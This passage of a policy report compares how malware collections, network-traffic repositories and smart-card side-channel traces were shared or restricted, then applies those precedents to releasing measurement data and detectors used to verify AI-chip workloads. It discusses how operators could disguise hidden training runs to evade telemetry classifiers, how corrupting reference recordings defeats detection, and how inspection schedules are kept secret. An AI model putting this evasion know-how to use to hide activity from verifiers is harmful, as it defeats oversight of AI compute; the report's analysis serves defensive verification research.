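No government appears to have adopted the levels by late 2026, and the Pathogen Data Board does not exist. US policy also has a competing aim, as the White House's Genesis Mission seeks to speed up research by training AI on huge scientific datasets. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026), a policy memo from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, tries to serve both aims. It argues that American biological data are scattered across incompatible systems, and proposes managed access as part of a framework to make them easier to use and more secure.

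## Network traffic and malware collections

From 2006, the US government ran a scheme that vetted people who wanted access to internet traffic recordings and other security data. Malware researchers, by contrast, have published large malware collections and trained detectors that anyone can download, including malware writers.

### Why researchers need real data

A program that detects network attacks must distinguish them from ordinary traffic, and a researcher who invents the traffic may leave out whatever makes this difficult. *Valuing Cybersecurity Research Datasets* (Moore, Kenneally and colleagues, 2019) cites an analysis of leading security papers from 2012 to 2016. About half of the papers used existing datasets or created new ones. Of the existing datasets, 76 per cent were public, but researchers released only 15 per cent of those they created.

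Traffic recordings are risky to share because they contain internet addresses, which can identify people or reveal a company's business relationships. Anonymising the addresses makes it harder to reconstruct an attack and test a defence against it. IMPACT (2017) warned its users that even traffic sent to unused addresses can be sensitive, because it may show which computers are compromised or badly configured.

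Some companies avoid the problem by giving a single research team private access. The *Workshop on Overcoming Measurement Barriers to Internet Research (WOMBIR 2021) Final Report* (claffy, Clark and colleagues, 2021) points out that a company employee is often a co-author of the resulting paper and nobody else can check the analysis.

Sharing malware carries a different risk, since a recipient might run it by accident or reuse it in an attack. Training a malware detector also requires harmless programs, which can be harder to share than malware because many are under copyright.

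### How PREDICT and IMPACT vetted researchers

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) launched PREDICT, a repository of security data, in 2006 and renamed it IMPACT at the end of 2015. It offered data such as attack recordings, internet routing records, spam and firewall logs. A coordinating centre listed the data but held none of it, and DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment* compares this arrangement to a library catalogue. Outside hosts, often the organisations that had collected the data, stored it and sent it directly to approved researchers.

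| Class of data | What the researcher agreed to | Who reviewed the request |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Online terms of use | Nobody, once the researcher had an account |
| Quasi-restricted | Online terms of use | The data provider |
| Restricted | A signed memorandum of agreement | The coordinating centre and the data provider |

A researcher could open an account only if the centre approved their employer. The centre then emailed a contact there to confirm that the researcher belonged to the organisation. IMPACT's procedures allowed about 72 hours to review a complete request for quasi-restricted or restricted data, whereas requests for human genomic data often take months. The centre checked that restricted data suited the proposed project but did not judge the project's merits.

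Approval lasted 12 months. Researchers then had to apply for an extension or dispose of the data within 30 days, and those who did neither could not obtain anything else. The standard agreements limited what researchers could use the data for and required them to store it securely. For very sensitive data, a provider could let researchers run an analysis without seeing the raw records.

Only researchers in the United States and seven partner countries could apply: Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. A coordinator in each partner country vetted the local applicants.

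These checks kept out anonymous users but would probably not have stopped a dishonest researcher at an approved university. Moore and colleagues give no figures for misuse, so it is unclear from their study whether the vetting prevented any harm.

### Demand for the data, and what it was worth

By September 2018, 14 providers had offered 209 datasets through the programme and received 2,276 requests. DHS counted 1,987 users in mid-2017, of whom 39 per cent were commercial and 36 per cent academic.

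Moore and colleagues tested whether restrictions had reduced demand since 2016, controlling for the data's type and age. Restricted datasets received about five fewer approved requests each than unrestricted ones. Quasi-restricted datasets received between three and four more, although the evidence for that difference is weaker. A likely explanation for the higher demand is that providers restricted the data researchers most wanted, such as recordings of attacks.

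In a survey of approved applicants, 60 per cent of the 114 who replied had used the data they requested. Of those users, 72 per cent said they would not otherwise have collected it themselves. Moore and colleagues also estimated how much collection work the programme had saved, by multiplying the number of requests by a provider's median annual cost:

2,276 × $291,575 ≈ $663.6 million

This figure is probably much too high, because it assumes that every applicant would have spent that amount. If only 60 per cent used the data, and only 28 per cent of those would have collected it themselves, the saving falls to about $110 million. That lower figure still assumes each user would have paid for a full year of a provider's work. Kenneally also managed IMPACT for DHS, so the original estimate is not independent. It also leaves out the value of research that would not have happened without the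 data, which may be the programme's main benefit.

### How the programme ended

In 2018 IMPACT announced that it would close that December for lack of funding, according to a message that Woodcock (2018) quoted on a mailing list for network operators. Researchers would lose the right to keep using data they already had. However, CAIDA, an internet research centre in San Diego that supplied data to IMPACT, had DHS funding for its work on the programme under an agreement that ran until August 2020.

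Because outside hosts held the data, some could outlast the programme. Woodcock wrote that Packet Clearing House, another provider, would continue to offer its data directly. Public funding had paid more for long-running collection than for secret data. According to Packet Clearing House, any researcher with an internet connection could have collected the same kind of data, but not necessarily for as long or from as many places.

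The 2021 workshop found this to be a general problem, because most research grants last about three years and maintaining a collection is much harder than starting one. A later proposal, *Designing a Global Measurement Infrastructure to Improve Internet Security (GMI3S) Proposal*, by claffy, Clark and Huffaker, includes a code of conduct for sensitive traffic data. Under the code, recipients could not repost the data or try to identify people in it, but they could publish the examples reviewers need to check a result.

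### EMBER: features and a working detector

Malware detection is a closer parallel to checking AI chips, because the people under suspicion try to look harmless. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) describes the data and code for a static malware detector, which examines a file without running it. The security company Endgame published both in 2018.

EMBER covers 1.1 million Windows files. The training set has 300,000 malicious, 300,000 harmless and 300,000 unlabeled files, and the test set has 100,000 malicious and 100,000 harmless files. Endgame released measurements of each file, but not the files themselves. The measurements include the file's size, the system functions it uses and how often each byte value occurs. Endgame also released a hash that identifies each original file.

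Anderson and Roth withheld the files partly because of copyright and the terms of VirusTotal, a commercial service that scans files with many antivirus products. They also worried about promoting a large malware collection to people who might not handle it safely. Anyone with suitable access to VirusTotal can still use the hashes to download the original files, so in practice EMBER's measurements are open and its files are available through a commercial service.

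Endgame was much less cautious about the detector and published the trained model. Anderson and Roth gave a threshold at which it caught about 93 per cent of malicious test files and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. The intended uses they listed included research on attacking and defending such detectors. An evader would have everything that Rahman and Tajdari gave their white-box evader of a GPU detector. But the EMBER model was a benchmark with default settings, and malware that evades it may not evade a commercial product.

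The high detection rate is also partly due to easy test files. Anderson and Roth counted a file as malicious only if more than 40 antivirus products had flagged it, so the test left out malware that most products missed.

### SOREL-20M: disabled malware

In December 2020 the security companies Sophos and ReversingLabs released SOREL-20M, a collection almost 20 times as large. It covers 19.7 million Windows files and includes 9.9 million complete malware samples, which the publishers altered so they would not run. It provides only measurements and other metadata for the harmless programs because of possible intellectual-property claims.

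Harang and Rudd (2020), in *SOREL-20M*, argue that EMBER was too small to compare detectors at the very low false-alarm rates that users need. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one harmless file in 100,000. With EMBER's test set, a researcher would expect one false alarm, far too few to measure the rate reliably. SOREL-20M has 2,834,441 harmless test files, so the expected number is:

2,834,441 / 100,000 ≈ 28

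The malware samples also let researchers invent new measurements, which EMBER allows only for those who can obtain the original files.

| | EMBER (2018) | SOREL-20M (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Files covered | 1.1 million | 19.7 million |
| Malware samples included | None | 9.9 million, disabled |
| Harmless programs included | None | None |
| Trained detectors included | One | Ten |

In its announcement, *Sophos-ReversingLabs (SOREL) 20 Million sample malware dataset* (2020), Sophos AI acknowledged that a skilled attacker might restore the samples or learn techniques from them. It considered this a small risk because attackers have easier and cheaper sources. The samples had also been circulating for some time, so Sophos AI expected antivirus products to recognise most of them and the servers the malware depended on to be gone. It published the hashes so that other companies could block any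 samples they had missed.

The claim about other sources is convincing, since VirusShare, a public malware collection, now offers more than 41 million files. The rest of the argument is mostly predictions, which the announcement does not test. The argument also covers only the malware samples and does not address whether the ten trained detectors could help someone design malware that evades detection.

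### EMBER2024 and malware that antivirus products missed

Malware changes quickly, and by 2024 both collections were several years old. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes a replacement built by some of EMBER's creators and other researchers. The new collection covers 3.2 million files collected between September 2023 and December 2024, including Android, Linux and PDF files. As before, the researchers withheld the original files but released measurements, hashes and trained detectors, this time 14 of them. They also published the code for building the collection so that others can update it.

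EMBER2024 adds a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that about 70 antivirus products all missed at first. At least five products flagged each file when VirusTotal rescanned it 30 or more days later. Joyce and colleagues tested a detector on these files, on ordinary malware, and on malware from families (groups of related programs) absent from the detector's training data. Each test used the same 303,000 harmless files.

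| Malware in the test | Malicious files | Average precision | Score expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 303,000 | 0.997 | 0.50 |
| New families | 2,709 | 0.899 | 0.01 |
| Missed by antivirus products at first | 6,315 | 0.572 | 0.02 |

Average precision is 1 if the detector ranks every malicious file above every harmless one. It tends to fall when malicious files are rare, which exaggerates the gap between the first row and the others. Rarity cannot explain why the detector did worse on the challenge files than on the new families, since there were more than twice as many challenge files. The chance that the detector ranks a random malicious file above a random harmless one does not depend on how rare malicious files are. It fell from 99.7 per cent for ordinary malware to 95.4 per cent for the challenge files, so ranking errors became about 15 times as common.

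The makers of these files could not have practised on the EMBER2024 detector, because it did not yet exist. Malware can therefore be hard for a detector to recognise even if its makers have never seen that detector. These makers might have practised on the earlier EMBER models, which rely on similar measurements, but the test cannot show whether they did.

Public contests address the effect of access more directly. Joyce and colleagues mention competitions, including one that Microsoft announced in 2021, in which participants tried to evade machine-learning detectors, but do not report success rates. Their retrospective therefore does not show how much knowing a detector helped.

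### Who benefited from the releases

EMBER gave defenders a common test that could expose faulty detectors. Anderson and Roth used it to check the Adobe Malware Classifier, a free tool whose training data Adobe had never released. The classifier wrongly flagged 53 per cent of harmless files and missed 8 per cent of malicious ones. Anderson and Roth could not tell whether old training data or a biased selection of files caused the errors, and outsiders could not easily find out without the original data.

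Joyce and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of EMBER from over 350 institutions. They sorted a sample of the citing papers with the help of an AI model and found that 36 per cent concerned defence and 18 per cent concerned attacks, such as ways to evade detection. But research on attacks can help defenders, and criminals seldom publish papers, so these percentages are weak evidence of whether attackers or defenders gained more.

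Neither the release papers nor the retrospective measures whether criminals used the data, or whether products blocked more malware because of it. Researchers could look for harm by comparing EMBER's public model with a similar unreleased model. If malware writers tested their malware against the public model, new malware should evade it more often than the unreleased one. Both models would need training files from the same period, because any detector gets worse as malware changes. The benefit to defenders is harder to isolate, since companies also improve their products with private data.

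Researchers were still using the older release in 2026. *A Unified Evaluation of Learning-Based Similarity Techniques for Malware Detection* (2026) relies on an expanded version of the 2018 EMBER data, and *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) uses a classifier trained on that data to study evasion. A fixed public target makes results easier to compare, but success against a model from 2018 may be weak evidence of success against the detectors companies use now.

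## Chip security laboratories: public traces and restricted attack knowledge

Malware researchers published working detectors along with their data. Smart-card security specialists have published large collections of power traces since 2008, but a European expert group keeps its detailed descriptions of attacks confidential.

### How a laboratory tests a card

The chip in a bank card or passport holds a secret key, a long number that it uses to encrypt messages or prove that it is genuine. The key should never leave the chip. But the chip's power draw and radio emissions vary slightly with the numbers it is processing, so measuring them can reveal the key, much as measuring an AI chip's emissions can reveal a model's design.

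Three parties take part in certifying a chip, as Masure, in *Side-channel Analysis of Cryptographic Implementations*, outlines for France. The developer makes the chip, a licensed laboratory tests it, and a government agency issues the certificate. A typical evaluation goes roughly like this:

1. The developer writes a security target, which identifies the product and the threats it should withstand.
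2. The laboratory studies the design and lists possible weaknesses.
3. It records the chip's power draw or radio emissions during many encryptions and uses statistics to check whether the recordings depend on secret values.
4. If they do, the laboratory tries to recover the key, or estimates how much effort that would take.
5. The agency reviews the findings and decides whether to certify the chip.

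Testing a new chip takes about three person-months, according to *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a guide from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Laboratories sometimes save time by testing samples with a known key, because they can tell at once whether they have recovered it.

The laboratories work under the Common Criteria, an international standard that grades resistance to attack from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. According to CENELEC's draft European standard *prEN 50764:2026* (2026), the top two levels correspond to "moderate" and "high" attack potential.

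Makers of passports, electronic-signature cards, SIM cards, payment terminals and tachographs (which record lorry drivers' hours) use these certificates. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will also require an outside assessment of secure chips, because it classes them as critical products. According to CEN-CENELEC's *CRA Standards Unlocked* (2025), a certificate under the EU scheme, EUCC, can serve as evidence of compliance, but only for the parts of the product it covers.

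### Public traces with harmless keys

Télécom ParisTech, a French engineering university, opened the first DPA Contest in August 2008, named for differential power analysis, a family of methods for extracting keys from power traces. The university published traces from an encryption circuit and invited anyone to find the key. Its *Available Power Traces Tables* lists what came with each trace, including the original message, the encrypted result and the key itself.

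The French security agency, ANSSI, released a similar collection called ASCAD in 2018, and later a larger version.

| Collection | Source of the traces | Number of traces | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| First DPA Contest | Encryption circuit | More than 80,000 | One |
| DPA Contest 4.2 | Programmable smart card | 80,000 | 16 |
| ASCAD, fixed-key version | Programmable smart card | 60,000 | One |
| ASCADv2 | General-purpose microcontroller | 800,000 | Varies between recordings |

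The traces are meant to help people recover a key, but the researchers chose these keys for the experiment and the keys protect nothing. Publishing traces would be reckless if the key were protecting something. Because the key is known, researchers can also check their answers against it. Aisylab, a research group at Delft University of Technology, prints the key beside the download link for its traces.

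But a substitute key does not hide how the chip leaks. If a card company published traces from its current product, recorded with a test key, an attacker could study them and use what they learned on customers' cards, which would have different keys but the same chip. The public collections reduce this risk by using chips that are not current security products. Télécom ParisTech described the first contest's targets as "academic, unprotected and whitebox" and said it did not want to encourage piracy of commercial hardware. Later rounds added protected designs, but the university had built these for research too.

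### How shared traces made methods comparable

Before 2008, each laboratory usually tested its methods on its own traces. If one team needed 1,000 traces to find a key and another needed 3,000, the first might have had a better method, a quieter circuit or a more sensitive probe. With shared traces, researchers can attribute the difference to the method.

Many researchers who used neural networks also did not publish their networks' settings. In *Study of Deep Learning Techniques for Side-Channel Analysis* (2018), Prouff, Strullu and colleagues released ASCAD with their own settings and the source code of the chip's encryption program, so that others could reproduce every step. ANSSI wanted ASCAD to serve the same purpose as MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that machine-learning researchers have long used to compare their programs.

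The public ASCAD traces seem to have let researchers compare attack methods on the same data. *Keep It Unbiased* (2021) tests four published neural networks and a simpler statistical method on these traces, and finds that the simpler method outperforms most of the networks. *Machine Learning-Based AES Key Recovery via Side-Channel Analysis on the ASCAD Dataset* (2025) still describes the collection as a widely used benchmark.

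A weakness of public benchmarks is that researchers can tune a method to their particular traces. The second DPA Contest therefore kept some traces private. Télécom ParisTech's *How to Play* describes a practice set of 640,000 traces, 20,000 for each of 32 keys. Entrants developed their programs on this set, and the organisers scored them on the private traces. The organisers posted scores immediately but held back the submitted programs until the deadline, and entrants could ask them never to publish the code.

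For the fourth contest, the university also released the full design and source code. In August 2015 it announced that two outside researchers, Zdeněk Martinásek and Liran Lerman, had found a bug in the program running on the card during the recordings, so anyone relying on the published design would have misunderstood the 80,000 traces. The contest also attracted people from well beyond the usual laboratories. A team from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an entrant from a German company won its first round.

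### The confidential catalogue

The JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup, or JHAS, maintains the restricted material. It grew out of an informal group of chip and card makers, software developers, laboratories, certification bodies and service providers. Merle's *Rating Attack Potential for Smartcards* lists comparable results from different laboratories as one of the group's aims. A chip should not pass in one country and fail in another because the testers knew about different attacks.

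JHAS produces a public rating method and a confidential catalogue called *Attack Methods for Smartcards and Similar Devices*. An attack-experts group at the standards body GlobalPlatform (2026) also uses the rating method. According to *A Systematic Appraisal of Side Channel Evaluation Strategies*, by Azouaoui, Bellizia and colleagues, the catalogue describes attacks that laboratories must consider during an evaluation. ENISA's public guide outlines the main types of attack and refers readers to the certification bodies for details. JHAS members have used theoretical designs in the worked examples they present publicly, partly to protect chip makers, as Schröder explained on the group's behalf.

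Eurosmart's *JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup* describes JHAS as industry-led and lists the kinds of organisation that belong, but gives no criteria for joining. Eurosmart, a trade association, runs the group, and its director works for the chip maker STMicroelectronics.

Laboratories face more formal checks. They need accreditation and, for the highest levels of assurance, also an authorisation covering their technical skill and ability to protect confidential information. *Inter-CESTI* (2020) describes an exercise in which ten licensed French laboratories each examined part of the same device, WooKey. The assessors considered the laboratories' methods, test plans and findings. The published account includes reproducible results, so outsiders can judge some of the laboratories' work even though they cannot read the catalogue.

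### What EUCC changed

The rating method was public before EUCC. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024) is free to read, and ENISA based its current version on that text. The main change is that the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) made the current version legally binding for certifications that begin on or after 29 December 2025. The regulation also lists the requirements for laboratories.

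The regulation now also requires ENISA to publish the security target for every EUCC certificate in English, so a buyer can check which threats the developer claims to have addressed. While the Commission was consulting on the change, Eurosmart (2025) asked it to release only sanitised versions, without sensitive details. Outsiders could not learn from either version which attacks a laboratory tried, and the detailed attack descriptions remain confidential under EUCC.

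### Points for keeping a design secret

Under the public rating method, a laboratory scores how hard an attack is. It gives separate points for finding the attack and for repeating it on another copy of the product, on the assumption that the second attacker has full instructions from the first. A higher total means a more resistant product. Here is a made-up attack in which the design is public:

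| Factor | Finding the attack | Points | Repeating it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | More than a month | 5 | Less than a week | 4 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
| Copies of the product | 30 to 99 | 2 | Fewer than 10 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public | 0 | Public | 0 |
| Total | | 15 | | 10 |

The overall score is 25. A score of 25 to 30 means that the product resists attackers with moderate potential, and 31 or more means that it resists those with high potential. Now suppose that the attack depends on design information that the developer keeps secret:

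| Who has the information | Points added | New total | Resists attackers with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 0 | 25 | Moderate potential |
| Other organisations, under a non-disclosure agreement | 2 | 27 | Moderate potential |
| Certain teams at the developer | 4 | 29 | Moderate potential |
| Teams with a strict need to know | 6 | 31 | High potential |
| A few individuals | 9 | 34 | High potential |

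The extra points apply only to finding the attack, because the instructions already contain whatever the second attacker needs to know. Secrecy alone can therefore raise this chip's rating from moderate to high, or from AVA_VAN.4 to AVA_VAN.5. The laboratory adds six points for closely guarded information, one more than it would add if finding the attack required a machine costing over €200,000.

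The benefit to developers is limited. Nine points will not lift a product that scores below 22 to the top band. A higher category covers information that exists only on highly secured computer systems, and an attack that needs such information automatically counts as too difficult to be useful. But the laboratory adds points only if the attack needs the secret. If an attacker could work out the missing details with extra effort worth three points, the chip would score 28, and guarding the design more closely would not help. For the more secret categories, auditors also inspect the developer's sites to check that the information is well protected.

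Developers have a reason to hide the design from everyone except the authorised laboratories that test it. Showing it to those laboratories does not lose them any points.

The method also shows how publishing an attack makes it more dangerous. In the example, 15 of the 25 points are for finding the attack, so someone with the finished instructions would face only the other ten points of difficulty. ENISA calls full sharing a worst case, since rival criminal groups might keep an attack to themselves. Once the certification bodies decide that a new technique is well established, laboratories stop giving points for inventing it. An unchanged chip can then score lower in a later assessment, and if it fails, the certification body has to withdraw the chip's certificate.

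### Whether the closed group shuts out useful researchers

Bronchain and Standaert (2020), in *Side-Channel Countermeasures’ Dissection and the Limits of Closed Source Security Evaluations*, argue that certification rewards "security by obscurity", contrary to Kerckhoffs's principle. A developer who publishes a chip's design may get a lower rating than if the design had stayed secret. Academics who want to study a certified product must first spend a long time reconstructing its design. This work has little scientific value, and legal action may stop them from publishing what they find.

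Bronchain and Standaert support the argument with their own result. ANSSI had published a protected encryption program, and its preliminary tests had found no leak in up to 100,000 recordings. Bronchain and Standaert, who had the source code, recovered the full key from fewer than 2,000. This is good evidence that outsiders with access to a design can find serious weaknesses, but weaker evidence against the licensed laboratories, because ANSSI had done only basic tests and did not claim that the program was ready for certification. A laboratory would also normally have seen the design.

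The same result gives developers some reason for secrecy. Azouaoui and colleagues, from universities, chip companies and the French government, note that the attack would have been much harder without the source code. They recommend that evaluators start with an attacker who knows everything about the product, then work out how much harder each missing piece of knowledge makes the attack. Reporting both results instead of a single total would let buyers see how much of a product's security depends on secrecy.

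JHAS's supporters reply that testers need a detailed, up-to-date list of attacks. According to an insider's account in CARDIS's *Workshop on Physical Attacks*, the general Common Criteria method could not show whether evaluations covered attacks close to the state of the art, and JHAS and its predecessors spent years filling that gap. Another argument for confidentiality is that criminals might be able to use a published attack for years, since ENISA estimates that card issuers replace a generation of cards every three to five years.

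This reply justifies a shared catalogue and some delay before publication, but not permanent secrecy or the exclusion of independent researchers. JHAS could release entries once the affected cards were out of use, or admit more academics under non-disclosure agreements, although the agreements would restrict what those academics could publish. The closed system already draws on public research, because expert testers are expected to be able to carry out newly published attacks. It releases much less information in return, and nobody outside can check whether the catalogue has kept up with public research.

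Other schemes publish more. Anyone may share GlobalPlatform's *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2025), which covers another chip certification scheme. The US standard FIPS 140-3 relies on published tests for leakage. Azouaoui and colleagues consider those tests less demanding than a European smart-card evaluation, but they attribute this to the US scheme keeping testing as cheap as possible. Their comparison is therefore not evidence that publishing the tests made them weaker.

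## What the cases share and how they bear on AI measurement data

Data holders in the five older regimes had to decide which data outsiders could have, and people who measure AI chips now face the same decision. The table compares all eight cases.

| Case | What is sensitive | Adversary | Who decides on access | What is open | How users are vetted | Evidence of harm or benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
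| H200 current recordings | Little, since the models are open | Operator hiding training | The researchers | All traces, including disguised ones | Not at all | An outsider found that two published detectors disagreed |
| Telemetry classifier | The fitted detector | Cloud customer or chip owner | The researchers | Workload programs; accounts differ on the classifier | Not at all | In tests, the best disguise escaped 94% of the time with access to the detector |
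| Working data centres | Customers' identities, model designs | Rivals, thieves, an operator under audit | The operator | Code, synthetic cases, coarse values | Outsiders get no raw data | Outsiders cannot rerun the TRACE analysis |
| Nuclear test monitoring | Information about host countries' sites | State testing in secret | Treaty organisation and host countries | Academic networks, some treaty stations | Project review and a contract | Outsiders could check claims about North Korean tests |
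| Warhead inspection | Warhead designs | Host passing fakes, inspector seeking secrets | The host government | One real spectrum, mock objects | Inspectors see only an agreed answer | Second-hand report that a laboratory inferred a warhead's type |
| Biological data | Pathogen details, participants' identities | Maker of a pathogen, or someone identifying participants | Journals, NIH committees, GISAID | Both H5N1 papers | Project review at NIH, registration at GISAID | NIH confirmed 40 violations in six years |
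| Network traffic and malware | Internet addresses, working malware | Hackers and malware writers | Data providers and security companies | Malware measurements, disabled samples, detectors | Employer and project checks for traffic, none for malware | Over 600 citations of EMBER; no count of criminal use |
| Chip security laboratories | Attack methods, product designs | Criminals attacking cards | Certification bodies and an industry group | Traces with harmless keys, the rating method | Accreditation of laboratories | Outsiders broke a program after basic tests had found no leak |

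Nobody in these cases has measured how often published data helped a real cheat or attacker. The closest evidence is laboratory tests of evasion and counts of broken rules, and NIH counted breaches without routinely looking for them. Benefits are easier to find because many came from outsiders catching mistakes, such as the bug in a smart-card benchmark or the malware classifier that flagged more than half of harmless files. Researchers publish such corrections, while evaders keep quiet, so the record probably makes openness look safer than it is.

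Many of the restrictions had little to do with evasion. The countries that host seismic stations, the participants in genetic studies and the operator of the TRACE test cluster would have reasons for privacy even if nobody cheated. Holders who published sensitive kinds of data often found a harmless stand-in, such as a key that protects nothing or malware that will not run. Researchers can make stand-ins for most AI measurements by running open models on a test chip, but not for a site's reference recording, which is useful only because it comes from that site.

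### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages because it feared misuse. Both the company and its critics borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers usually warn the maker of a faulty program before they publish the flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) replied in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that those arguments suit software unusually well, because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and it reaches users over the internet. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system.

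Shevlane and Dafoe weigh how much a publication helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. Publishing the design of a detection system, for example, may show someone how to avoid detection. The help to attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. The help to defenders depends on the same two factors, and also on how many more people would work on a solution, whether a good solution is possible and how much it would cost to put in place everywhere. Publication helps attackers most when they are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone".

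Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. They say researchers should ask what decision they want the whole field to make.

The framework covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the other benefits of open science. It also does not account for an operator whose secrets leak without helping anyone evade a check, or for the trust a government might gain by examining its rival's detector. A holder of AI measurements has to weigh both separately.

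### Applying the framework to AI measurements

Three of the factors vary widely between parts of a dataset: whether the evader could get the data without help, how the verifier could respond, and how long the data stay useful.

| Part | Could the evader get it alone? | Verifier's response to a leak | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labelled traces | Yes, from owned or rented chips | None needed | Probably for several chip generations |
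| Recordings of disguised workloads | Only by devising the disguises | Retrain the detector | Until detectors have learned the disguise |
| Analysis code | Mostly, from published papers | Choose new features, if any work | Years |
| Trained detector and thresholds | Only a rough copy | Retrain, with similar features | Partly outdated by each retraining |
| Reference recordings | Yes, if the evader is the operator | Record again over several days | Until the permitted work changes |
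| Inspection schedules | No | Draw new dates and chips | Until the inspection |
| Operator records | Only the operator's own | None: the secret is out | Possibly years |

Ordinary telemetry is cheap to collect. Rahman and Tajdari used cloud machines for all their data-centre chips, and their whole collection took about 117 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $4 an hour, repeating it would cost:

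117 × $4 ≈ $470

Almost anyone who could use those data to hide a training run could therefore collect them. Recordings from a current probe are a little harder to get because they require clipping a coil to the company's cables, which an operator can do but a cloud customer cannot.

A rough copy of a detector may mislead an evader. Kimpson built a classifier to a published design, and it missed almost all of one hidden run that a classifier fitted to the declared work caught. An evader who practised on the weaker classifier could still be caught by the stronger one. Withholding a detector can therefore be useful even when its design is public, as long as the verifier also withholds some of the recordings used to train it.

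Verifiers can respond to new disguises fairly well. A regulator could retrain a telemetry classifier on a new disguise and send the update to many sites, much like a software patch. Kimpson's signature check would be slower to repair, because inspectors would need a new reference recording at each site. A flaw in the sensors or chips would be more like the master-key problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes, for example, that if a cryptographic method built into a chip becomes obsolete, somebody has to replace the hardware. Signed telemetry could have the same problem.

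The second half of *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* describes a test that resembles the white-box round against the telemetry classifier. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a program that writes fake news articles, and a detector for those articles. When they used the detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe take this as a reason against making such detectors freely available. That reason is weaker for detectors of AI training, because disguising a training run well enough to pass the detector may still make the run much more expensive.

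Some parts of the data age much faster than others. Kimpson's detector flagged 0.1 per cent of an idle chip's windows on one day and 9 per cent on the next, so a reference recording can need rechecking within a day. A customer's identity in an operator's billing records could stay sensitive for years.

### Traces, disguises and code

The best argument for publishing ordinary labelled traces is that verification researchers have so few of them. The public recordings of electrical current all come from one type of chip, and nobody has published a long recording from a commercial site. The 1960s seismograph network shows how much a field can gain from comparable recordings made in many places. The strongest objection is that labelled traces can help someone train a program to recognise a model's design.

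Smart-card traces recorded with harmless keys are the obvious precedent for traces of open models, but the hardware differs. The organisers of the first smart-card contest avoided commercial security chips, whereas the H200 is a commercial product, so recordings of it may show how customers' chips leak information. This extra risk is modest unless the recordings are of a company's private models, which attackers could not record themselves.

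Detectors such as Gargiulo and Kulp's are weakest against unfamiliar disguises, and recordings of disguised workloads help defenders address that weakness. The case for restricting release is strongest when no detector can yet catch a disguise. Whoever discovers such a disguise could do as software security researchers do and warn the people who can fix the problem before publishing. However, nobody yet has the job of receiving such warnings for AI detectors.

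The programs that produce the disguises need separate treatment. Shevlane and Dafoe list forms of release ranging from basic results through code and datasets to easy-to-use tools, and point out that less capable attackers struggle to apply a paper that comes without code. A finished disguise program would remove that obstacle. Sophos and ReversingLabs disabled their malware samples to address a similar problem, but a disabled disguise program would also be of little use to defenders. Recordings give defenders most of the benefit of the programs at lower risk.

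The case for restricting analysis code is weak. The code shows which features a detector relies on, but the papers already list many of them. Publication lets outsiders find mistakes in filtering, labelling and arithmetic that could otherwise lead to a false accusation. The *TRACE artifact* keeps six earlier sets of results so that readers can see why the reported numbers changed. Publishing the source code of the French security agency's encryption program did make an attack much easier, but that program was meant to protect a secret, whereas analysis code only measures a signal.

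### Detectors and their thresholds

A detector can be accurate in tests and still be fragile. Kimpson's main classifier gave a score of zero to 98.8 per cent of the permitted windows used to set its threshold, so the usual 5 per cent rule set the threshold at zero. Once the classifier had decided that a window contained AI work, a single vote for training among 500 decision trees was enough to flag it. The classifier still performed well in the tests, but a small change in permitted work could have set off many false alarms. An accused operator would have good reason to want to know this.

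Releasing the detector would let an evader practise against it in private. Endgame's malware benchmark suggests a compromise. Verification researchers could publish a benchmark detector and retired versions of the working one. The benchmark detector would need to differ from the working detector in both training data and settings, or practising against one would help an evader beat the other.

A threshold should be released or withheld together with the detector it was set for. A published threshold is of little use to an evader who cannot calculate the detector's scores, and outsiders who have the scores but not the threshold cannot work out the false-alarm rate.

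### Reference recordings and inspection schedules

Outside researchers would learn a lot from a real site's reference recordings, including how varied commercial inference is and whether detectors built on one small model work on it. But the recordings might also reveal the design of the operator's models and how busy its service is. The best precedent is the warhead template, which both sides guard and do not publish.

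A small amount of hidden training can corrupt a reference recording. In one of Kimpson's tests, 18 of the 358 windows used to set the threshold contained training, or about a minute and a half in half an hour, and detection of one hidden run fell from 100 per cent to zero. Witnesses therefore need to watch throughout the recording. Publishing it later might not expose the problem, because readers may not know what the chip was doing.

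Inspection schedules are the easiest part to assess. An operator that knows the dates can arrange for staff and avoid disruption, but it can also change its work beforehand. Baker and colleagues suggest either measuring so often that such changes would be impractical, or measuring at random times. A fixed schedule could be public if measurements were that frequent, but random times have to stay secret until the inspection. The verifier can publish them afterwards so that others can check whether it singled out particular sites.

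Neither side should control the random draw. The data-centre gateway designed by Cankaya and colleagues generates random numbers with coin-flip protocols, so the operator and the verifier don't have to trust each other's processor. The same kind of protocol could choose chips for inspection, and the random choice could deter cheating as the inspector's does in the zero-knowledge warhead test. The protocol would need an extra step to keep the result from the operator until the inspectors arrive.

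### Operator records

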